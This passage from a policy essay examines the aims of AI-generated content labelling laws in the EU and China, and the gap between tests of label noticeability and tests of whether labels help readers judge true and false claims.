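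A test of such a law therefore has to measure belief in the claim and opinions of both candidates, and include a group that never saw the advertisement.

### Aims other than judging truth

Supporters of disclosure can reply that readers are entitled to know when AI made something, whether or not this helps them judge the news. eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described this as a "right to know" when the Code appeared.

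Disclosure laws can also aim to protect the people whom AI content depicts. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes videos that used a cloned voice of Lei Jun, the head of the electronics company Xiaomi. The videos, which drew more than 120 million views, made him seem to complain about traffic jams and holiday schedules and hurl vulgar insults. Lei had an interest in a label showing that he hadn't said those things, even if most viewers already knew.

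Hidden marks can also help investigators trace abuse. In an article translated by Geopolitechs as *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, Yu Yonghe of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, argues that the labels establish what is AI-generated, who generated it and where. He says they can help in intellectual property disputes, expose forged evidence in court and prevent abuse of online refunds.

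These aims are reason enough not to repeal a disclosure law merely because it leaves d′ unchanged. This argument is strongest for hidden marks, which can support tracing without affecting what ordinary readers believe. A visible label is harder to defend if it lowers belief in accurate reports, because the right to know then has to be weighed against the loss of true beliefs.

Labels also serve the right to know only if people notice them, and most of the British readers studied by Adena and colleagues probably overlooked or forgot the label.

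The European Commission also lists reducing misinformation among the purposes of Article 50 of the EU AI Act. *New Regulation on AI-generated Content* (Chen and Cui, 2025) reports that the Chinese regulator wants labels to help users identify false information. Evidence on whether labels improve discernment is directly relevant to both aims.

### Tests of marks and tests of readers

Neither Article 50 nor the Chinese measures require anyone to test whether labels help readers tell true from false. The EU Code does require AI companies to test their hidden marks and the tools that detect them.

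Researchers tested the EU icons on people in several member states before the Code's release. The European Commission reports that they measured how well people noticed and understood the icons, along with perceived authenticity and trust. Every design scored well on being noticed, and icons with an added word such as "modified" scored higher. This supports the decision to offer icons with words, but it does not show whether people who saw an icon judged the accompanying claim more accurately.

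Experts submitted research with a similar focus during the drafting. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, cited evidence that details of how someone used AI change how authentic a picture seems, and that too much information can lead people to ignore warnings. Such findings help designers choose a label that people read, but a label that more people read will also have a larger effect on belief, including belief in true claims.

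The evidence from China is mostly about how much content has been labeled. Yu writes that, within four months, major AI services had labeled more than 150 billion items and platforms had added notices to more than 220 million. In a survey one month after the law took effect, 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels, and 60% thought the labels helped them identify AI content. Yu also credits the system with leaving less room for false information, but none of these figures measures belief in true or false posts. In the Chinese experiment on health and food posts, a notice much like the platforms' own lowered belief in accurate posts and raised it in false ones. The experiment was small and its result unusual, so a larger test of the official wording is more urgent.

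The EU's icon survey could easily have tested whether labels help people tell true claims from false ones. It could have shown people true and false claims beside labeled and unlabeled pictures and asked whether each event had happened. The Commission plans to review its guidelines based on practical experience, and the Code sets up a task force to develop the icons further. Either could add that question without a change in the law.
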